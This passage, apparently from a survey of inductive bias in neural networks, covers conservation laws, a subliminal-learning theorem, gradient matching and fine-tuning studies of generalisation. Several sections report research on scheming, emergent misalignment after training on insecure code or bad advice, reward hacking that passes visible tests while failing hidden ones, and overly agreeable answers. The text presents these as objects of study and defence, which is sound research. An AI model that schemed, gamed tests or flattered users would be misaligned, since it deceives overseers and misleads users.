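Practical training breaks these laws, but we can often calculate how. Large steps shrink the difference a² − b², as in the flat-minima example. Weight decay of strength λ makes it shrink as exp(−2λt), so the network gradually loses this information about its initial weights. If Adam is simplified to use only the sign of the gradient, *a* and *b* change at the same rate while both are positive, so training conserves a − b instead.

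The laws also leave nearly everything about the learned function undetermined. A layer of 1,000 hidden units, each with 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, has 2 million weights but only 1,000 laws of this kind. These laws determine how a function's weights are divided between layers, which can affect the path of training but doesn't change the function. In the two-weight example, the data fixed the product at 10, and the conservation law determined only which pair of weights produced it.

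A 2025 theorem on subliminal learning also doesn't depend on network size. Subliminal learning occurs when a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's outputs picks up traits of the teacher that those outputs don't seem to contain. The theorem assumes that both models start from the same weights and that the teacher has taken one small training step from them.

For a network with a single output, the proof is short. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let *s* list how sensitive the output for some input is to each weight at the shared starting point. The teacher's output for that input has changed by about s·Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the student takes a small step of size η to imitate this output under the squared loss, its weights change by η(s·Δ)s. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

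η(s·Δ)²,

which is never negative. Suppose the teacher's step was a gradient step to strengthen some trait. To a first approximation, the student's step then can't weaken that trait, even if the input has nothing to do with it.

For example, suppose the teacher's step was (0.1, 0) and the student imitates it on an input with sensitivities (1, 2). With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.01, 0.02). It makes a tenth of the teacher's change to the first weight, and also changes the second weight, which the teacher's step didn't change. If the sensitivities were (0, 1), the student wouldn't move at all. The theorem therefore gives the sign of the effect but not its size, and it covers only one small step. A student that starts from different weights has different sensitivities, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

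These results hold at any size because they assume little about the network and the data, but for the same reason they predict little. For instance, the conservation laws apply both to a network learning true labels and to one learning random labels, so they can't explain why only the first generalises.

### The dispute over a theory of deep learning

Researchers disagree about whether these obstacles are temporary. Simon and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is the complexity of networks, not a lack of access to their workings. Researchers know the training equations exactly, and can record every weight and gradient and repeat any experiment they can afford. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every particle. Simon and colleagues expect a similar "learning mechanics", which would predict averages and other coarse quantities instead of individual weights.

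Proponents of learning mechanics also expect the theory to fail in many small or specially constructed cases, and they accept this in exchange for simple laws about realistic networks. On this view, Vardi and Shamir's theorem is less discouraging than it looks, because it rules out an exact law for every dataset, while learning mechanics needs only an approximate law for typical ones. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on knowing what typical data are like, which is one of the obstacles.

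*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical. The reviewer is more convinced that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. According to the review, the field has mostly explained known phenomena, and μP is its one notable application. The reviewer argues that even μP's rules could have come from experiments or toy models. The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics doesn't aim to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit one rigorously.

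The evidence partly supports the reviewer's objection. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents are a quantitative prediction about the average loss, but nobody has used theory to derive the algorithm that a large language model uses. The objection is too strong for small networks, because Morwani and colleagues derived the wave structure that their network uses for modular addition. Simon and colleagues count such work as part of learning mechanics.

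One commenter on the review argues instead that the theory of the learning process is already sophisticated, so its failure to explain the most advanced language models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory can yet derive this from the three tasks' loss functions alone.

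The reviewer replies that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, generalisation requires inductive bias in the learner as much as structure in the data, since a rock can't generalise however much data it gets. The reviewer also questions whether a satisfying explanation must exist. Simon and colleagues hold that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from data.

The results on scaling and word embeddings support this last position. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula uses only statistics of the text, but it holds just for networks that learn quickly within the usable context. Two ways of fitting word vectors to the same Wikipedia word counts also gave very different scores on analogies, which a theory of the data alone couldn't have predicted.

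## Measuring inductive bias directly in large models

Even when nobody can derive what a large network will learn, researchers can train one and measure its inductive biases. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for doing this systematically.

### The argument from alignment

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet in use. Its behaviour in new situations depends on which of the many solutions with similar training loss it has learned. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a 2025 research agenda, adds that some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to train away. One is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Such a model gets the same reward as one that behaves well for the intended reasons, so the inductive bias of training determines which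 of the two results.

The agenda proposes pairing a narrow training task with a test for some broader trait, repeating this for many traits, and then testing which changes to training alter the results. It mostly avoids the term "inductive bias" because its author agreed with a commenter who thought the term usually refers to much lower-level properties than scheming. A tendency to learn scheming would still be an inductive bias in the broad sense, because it would favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well, but nobody has connected such a tendency to quantities such as norm or rank.

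Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that bias can cause trouble even when the intended behaviour fits the training data best. They use singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings can compute the same function. A Bayesian learner assigns each region of weight space a probability, which depends on how well the region fits the data and how much space its good fits fill. For *n* training examples, the logarithm of this probability is approximately

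−nℓ − λ ln n,

plus a constant that is the same for every region. Here ℓ is the average loss of the region's best weights, and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower for broader basins.

Suppose a simple shortcut has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended solution, but a coefficient that is lower by 10. With n examples, the shortcut is more probable as long as 0.01n is smaller than 10 ln n, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. The intended solution is more probable beyond that point.

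SGD isn't Bayesian inference, so the Bayesian result shows only that SGD could behave this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers did something similar, first approaching a simpler solution and later settling on a more complex and accurate one. The simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks, so a bias towards simplicity is not bad in itself. The worry is that human values have many exceptions, so a simple rule that fits most of the training data could be a poor substitute for them.

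Measurements of bias can help predict future models only if the biases persist as models grow. Alignment researchers have therefore proposed collecting evidence of each bias from published experiments and checking whether it gets stronger or weaker with size. Encouragingly, some findings from simple systems have held in more complex ones. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer, and researchers have continued to find them in much larger networks with different architectures. Biologists who studied bacteria and the viruses that infect them discovered principles of genetics that also apply to humans.

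Findings about simple organisms often apply to complex ones because all life shares an ancestry, but small and large neural networks aren't guaranteed to share a mechanism. Even in biology, some findings about bacteria, such as how they reproduce, don't apply to people. A finding about small networks carries over to large ones when the mechanism behind it does, and researchers often identify that mechanism only afterwards. For instance, early image classifiers' preference for texture looked like a general property of such networks until ViT-22B turned out not to have it.

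### Gradient matching

One way to measure an implicit bias is to treat it as a hidden penalty and estimate that penalty from the trained weights. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) developed a method for this called gradient matching. If training settles at weights where the gradient of the loss is not zero, the gradient of the hidden penalty must be equal and opposite to it.

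Suppose a network has one weight *w* and the loss (3 − w)²/2, which is lowest at w = 3. Someone trains it with an added penalty of 0.5w²/2 but doesn't tell us the penalty's strength. The sum of loss and penalty is lowest where (w − 3) + 0.5w = 0, so training ends at w = 2. There, the gradient of the loss is 2 − 3 = −1. If we assume the penalty has the form λw²/2, its gradient at this point is 2λ. The two gradients cancel only if λ = 0.5, which is the strength used in training.

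But we had to guess the form of the penalty. A penalty of |w| would also have ended training at w = 2, with the same leftover gradient of −1. More weights help narrow down the form, because each one gives another equation. Suppose the network has a second weight with the loss (6 − w)²/2.

| Hidden penalty | Final weights | Leftover gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5w²/2 for each weight | 2 and 4 | −1 and −2 |
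| \|w\| for each weight | 2 and 5 | −1 and −1 |

With the squared penalty, the leftover gradient is larger for the larger weight, while with the absolute penalty it is the same for both. A good fit doesn't prove that the guess was right. If we fit the absolute penalty to the first row, the best strength is 1.5, which accounts for 90% of the squared length of the leftover gradient even though the form is wrong.

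Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on penalties they had added themselves. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units, using 36 combinations of an absolute and a squared penalty. The estimates were quite accurate for penalties of medium strength. They were less accurate for very weak penalties, which had too little effect on the gradient, and for very strong ones, which pushed most weights close to zero. The two penalties were indistinguishable there because the method required smoothing the absolute penalty near zero.

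Rudoler and colleagues next tested their method on early stopping, in which training ends before the loss reaches its minimum. In theory, early stopping in linear regression is equivalent to a certain penalty on the squares and products of the weights. With ten weights, this penalty has 55 coefficients, but one training run gives only ten equations. By combining ten runs on different data, they recovered all 55. From a single run they could fit only a simplified penalty with ten coefficients, which didn't match the theory. Yet training with this simplified penalty instead of stopping early gave exactly the same weights. A penalty can therefore reproduce the result of training on one dataset without correctly describing the bias.

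The method can also use the path of training instead of its end point. Barrett and Dherin derived that gradient descent with learning rate η approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss, which is the original loss plus a penalty of η/4 times the squared length of the original loss's gradient. For example, with a loss of w²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the weight from 1 to 0.9. In the same time, gradient flow would reach 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 with the penalty added. To check the derived value, Rudoler and colleagues estimated the strength of the penalty from the difference between actual steps and gradient flow. The largest network in these tests had five hidden layers of 1,600 units, or about 11.5 million weights, and was trained on 10,000 MNIST images.

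Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, was the hardest case to test. For linear models, theorists have shown that it acts like a squared penalty whose strength adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 deep networks on MNIST with different amounts of dropout and fitted a simple squared penalty to each, but the penalty explained only a small part of the leftover gradient. They then repeated the training for ten of the networks, using the fitted penalty in place of dropout.

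| Training | Median accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| With dropout | 98.35% |
| Without dropout or penalty | 97.86% |
| With the fitted penalty instead of dropout | 97.85% |

The fitted penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit, so a simple squared penalty does not adequately describe dropout in these networks.

More weights give gradient matching more equations, so a network's size isn't an obstacle in itself, but language models are difficult for other reasons. Developers train them in several stages with different data and objectives, and isolating the effect of one technique requires training with and without it. Published weights usually come without the training data or the optimiser's internal state. One-pass training stops while the loss is still falling, so the leftover gradient partly reflects unfinished learning. Even in the MNIST experiments, the method fitted a positive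 penalty to networks trained without dropout. Gradient matching can check theories in networks of modest size, but nobody has yet shown that it can measure the bias of a large language model.

### Training on ambiguous data

The tests of grammar against surface cues needed no formula for the bias. Experimenters trained models on data that fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, then tested them on cases where the rules disagreed. Experimenters should also check that the model can learn each rule from data that fit only that rule, because an apparent preference for one may just be an inability to learn the other.

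Suppose we fine-tune a language model on bad answers to financial questions. The data fit both the narrow rule "give bad financial advice" and the general rule "give bad advice". We can test which one the model learned by asking it medical questions.

A linear model shows how an inductive bias could decide between these rules. Every question shares a feature of strength *g*, and only financial questions have a second feature of strength *f*. The model has a weight for each feature, *a* and *b*, so its tendency to give bad advice is *ga* + *fb* for financial questions and *ga* for all others. The training questions are financial, and the desired output on them is 1. With both weights initially zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that satisfy *ga* + *fb* = 1, as in the two-weight network at the start.

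| Strength of general feature | Strength of financial feature | Final weights | Bad advice on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 |

The training rule and the desired output are the same in all three rows, but the behaviour spreads widely in the second and hardly at all in the third. In a language model, earlier training would determine the strength of such features. Adding good answers to other questions, with a desired output of 0, removes the ambiguity, because the only perfect fit then has a = 0 and the behaviour stays narrow. Language models aren't linear, but the evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear makes the comparison less far-fetched for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

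### Emergent misalignment

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". This spread of harmful behaviour beyond the training task is called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit the narrow rule "write insecure code", but they also fit a more general rule such as "behave harmfully".

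Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers about any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. The researchers attribute this difference to how they generated the answers. The effect doesn't depend on blatantly harmful examples, since the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

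Training may arrive at the general rule because it is much easier to reach than a narrow solution. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found this by comparing the efficiency and stability of the two kinds of solution. Roughly, an efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly. These properties resemble the small norms and flat minima that theorists have derived for simpler networks. In the second row of the linear example, a purely narrow solution would need a weight vector about three times as long as the one that training finds. The resemblance makes the theory a plausible explanation, but it doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in a language model.

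Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying the learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice, using several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. A run that had found a narrower solution would have had a lower training loss than another run and also behaved better on other subjects. Such differences shrank as they sampled more answers, which suggests that most were noise. In most of their experiments with different models and datasets, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The preference for the general solution therefore seems robust to the schedule, though they compared schedules on only one model and one dataset.

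Some of the harm may come from catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites part of the model's earlier safety training, rather than from a general rule such as "behave harmfully". Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted answers caused some too, which a harmful rule can't easily explain because those answers were presumably good. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), by contrast, found that fine-tuning on good answers rarely produced misaligned responses. To measure the bias towards a general rule, researchers therefore need to compare bad training data with good data on the same questions and attribute only the difference to the rule.

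The fine-tuned models also gave harmful answers to some questions much more often than to others. Zhang and colleagues measured this by having other language models score the harmlessness of answers to 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 ordinary ones. The scores correlated weakly with the original pretrained model's, at about 0.3 on average. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in the scores afterwards. The narrow data therefore don't teach the model one uniform harmful rule, and their effect depends partly on what the model had learned before.

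Other behaviours also spread unevenly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political views shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training data, but the shift still affected a separate task that tests for gender bias.

### Which behaviours stay narrow

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict before training how far a behaviour would spread. They fine-tuned 120 models, starting from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users too readily, or writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The last is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. Every training example began with the same system prompt (an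 instruction that precedes the user's message), so the data fit both "always do this" and "do this only after this prompt".

Narrowness here is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of its answers under the training prompt and in 30% on average under the others, its narrowness is 60 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it acts as without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to this default should change the model everywhere, while a more distinctive prompt should have a more local effect. To test this, before fine-tuning they averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt, and measured how far each average was from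 the default, the average with no prompt. Prompts farther from the default led to narrower behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. In the linear example, a more distinctive prompt corresponds to a stronger local feature, as in the third row.

They also located the behaviours inside the fine-tuned models by replacing some activations with those of the original model. Restoring the activations at the system prompt removed more of the narrow behaviours, while restoring those at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which is the same under every prompt, removed more of the broad ones. The two rules therefore seem to depend on different parts of the input, although the evidence covers only the goblin and reward-hacking models.

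A correlation across prompts could have many causes, so Zhao and colleagues also ran an intervention. Before teaching the model a behaviour under a "playful" prompt, they used ordinary web text to train it to answer under that prompt as it would under another. The last three columns of the table show the narrowness, in percentage points, of the behaviours it then learned.

| Answers that the playful prompt was made to match | Distance from default | Goblins | Agreeing too readily | Reward hacking |
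|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| "Amnesiac" persona | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| "Competitor" persona | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Moving the prompt close to the default removed most or all of the narrowness for two behaviours, but goblins stayed mostly confined to the playful prompt. Goblins also spread more in the "competitor" row than in the "amnesiac" row, even though "competitor" is farther from the default. Distance from the default therefore helps predict how much a behaviour spreads, but it is not the only predictor.

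Earlier training had an even larger effect when it involved the same behaviour. Goblin training under other prompts had a narrowness of 63.5, but this fell to 4.8 when Zhao and colleagues had first taught the model to mention goblins without any system prompt. Two models can therefore learn different rules from the same final training data because of their earlier training, just as the two-weight network's fit depended on its starting weights. A pretrained language model's starting weights contain the results of all its earlier training, so they can be a major source of inductive bias.

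Which rule a model learns depends on the training procedure as well as the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, and added a penalty for changing the model's answers under a reference persona. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a method that leaves the training data unchanged and trains models to write insecure code without making them broadly misaligned.

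### Tracing answers to training examples

Behavioural tests show which rule a model follows, but not which training examples caused it to follow that rule. Influence functions estimate how a model would have changed if one example had been missing from its training data. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is the average of (w − y)²/2 over three examples with y = 1, 2 and 6. Training ends at w = 3, the average of the three y values. Without the third example, it would end at w = 1.5.

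To avoid retraining, one can estimate the change from the gradient and the curvature at the end of training. Removing one of *n* examples changes the weights by approximately

(1/n) H⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of that example's loss and H is the Hessian of the average loss. In this case the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated change is −1, compared with the true change of −1.5. The estimate is poor because removing one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the error in this simple model would be only about 0.1%.

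Multiplying the estimated change in each weight by an answer's sensitivity to that weight, then summing over all the weights, gives the estimated effect on that answer. The neural tangent kernel also measures how training on one input affects the output on another, but only for a single small step. The influence function includes the Hessian because the other training examples would pull the weights back more in some directions than in others.

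Finding the training passages that most influence a language model's answer could reveal a bias in how the model generalises. If those passages mostly share the answer's words, the model is relying on surface similarity, whereas if they express the same idea in different words, it is relying more on meaning. Repeating the comparison in models of several sizes, trained on the same text, would show whether the balance changes with size.

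The method is hard to apply to large models. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but one-pass training stops earlier. An influence score for a large model is therefore an estimate of what retraining without the example would do, and checking it directly would require that retraining.

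A model's internal features can also connect its behaviour with its training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that often have recognisable meanings. Between 7% and 27% of the features became more or less active after fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. In all the models, misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It weakened those related to refusals, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

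These changes inside the models fit a general rule about what kind of character to play better than a rule about one subject. They also agree with Zhao and colleagues' account, in which behaviour spreads when training alters a shared persona. But they don't explain why changing these features was the easiest way for training to reduce the loss.

### Objections to relying on measurement

The most basic objection is that a measured preference reflects both inductive bias and training data. A model that gives harmful medical advice after training on bad financial advice may do so because its pretraining text often described people who were harmful in many ways. Researchers can partly answer this objection by changing one factor and holding the others fixed, as Zhao and colleagues did with a model's earlier training. This is affordable for fine-tuning, but repeatedly pretraining a large model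 on altered text is extremely expensive.

Artificial tasks offer more control than natural text. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* uses shortest-path problems on maps to separate the effects of the data, the training method and the way a model produces its answers. The models did well on new maps but consistently failed when the problems required longer paths. Such results are easier to interpret than those from natural text, but they may reveal less about how a model generalises from ordinary language.

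Few developers can afford to train a large model more than once, so a measured preference may also be an accident of one run. Suppose training is equally likely to produce either of two rules. Three runs will then all produce the same rule in a quarter of experiments, which could easily look like a consistent bias. Ten runs will all agree in only one of 512 experiments. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat many times, but runs that start from the same pretrained model share any accidents of its pretraining. Zhao and colleagues' 120 models, for example, come from only two pretrained ones.

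The results may also hold only for the models tested, which are far smaller than the largest ones in use. Researchers can test this by measuring a bias at several sizes, predicting its strength in the next larger model and checking the prediction. This is better than assuming that a single result holds everywhere, but a trend can still break, as it did at Xiao's scaling-law crossovers.

Any one test has a similar limit. An ambiguous-data experiment compares only the rules the experimenter thought of, just as gradient matching compares only the penalties someone proposed. If the experiment compares two rules and the model has learned a third that agrees with one of them on every test question, the result will be misleading. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for this reason that testing can't provide enough assurance about widely used general AI systems, and that researchers must also study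 the internal structure that produces the answers.

The remaining objection is that without a theory, we can't tell when a measurement will stop holding. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer the view that empirical methods are enough, since machine learning has advanced this far with little theory of how networks generalise. Engineers first improved the steam engine by trial and error, but as they pushed it to higher pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, and making it safe required thermodynamics. Hoogland (2025) draws the same parallel in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

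The comparison with thermodynamics supports having a theory, but it doesn't count against measurement, because engineers had working engines to study long before they had the theory. Measurements can also test theories, as gradient matching did for dropout. A theorem adds a list of conditions to check. From the conditions of Lyu and Li's margin theorem, we can tell in advance that it doesn't cover a standard language model. Zhao and colleagues' correlation between narrowness and distance from the default persona has no such list, so we would have to measure it again to find out whether it holds for a much larger model.
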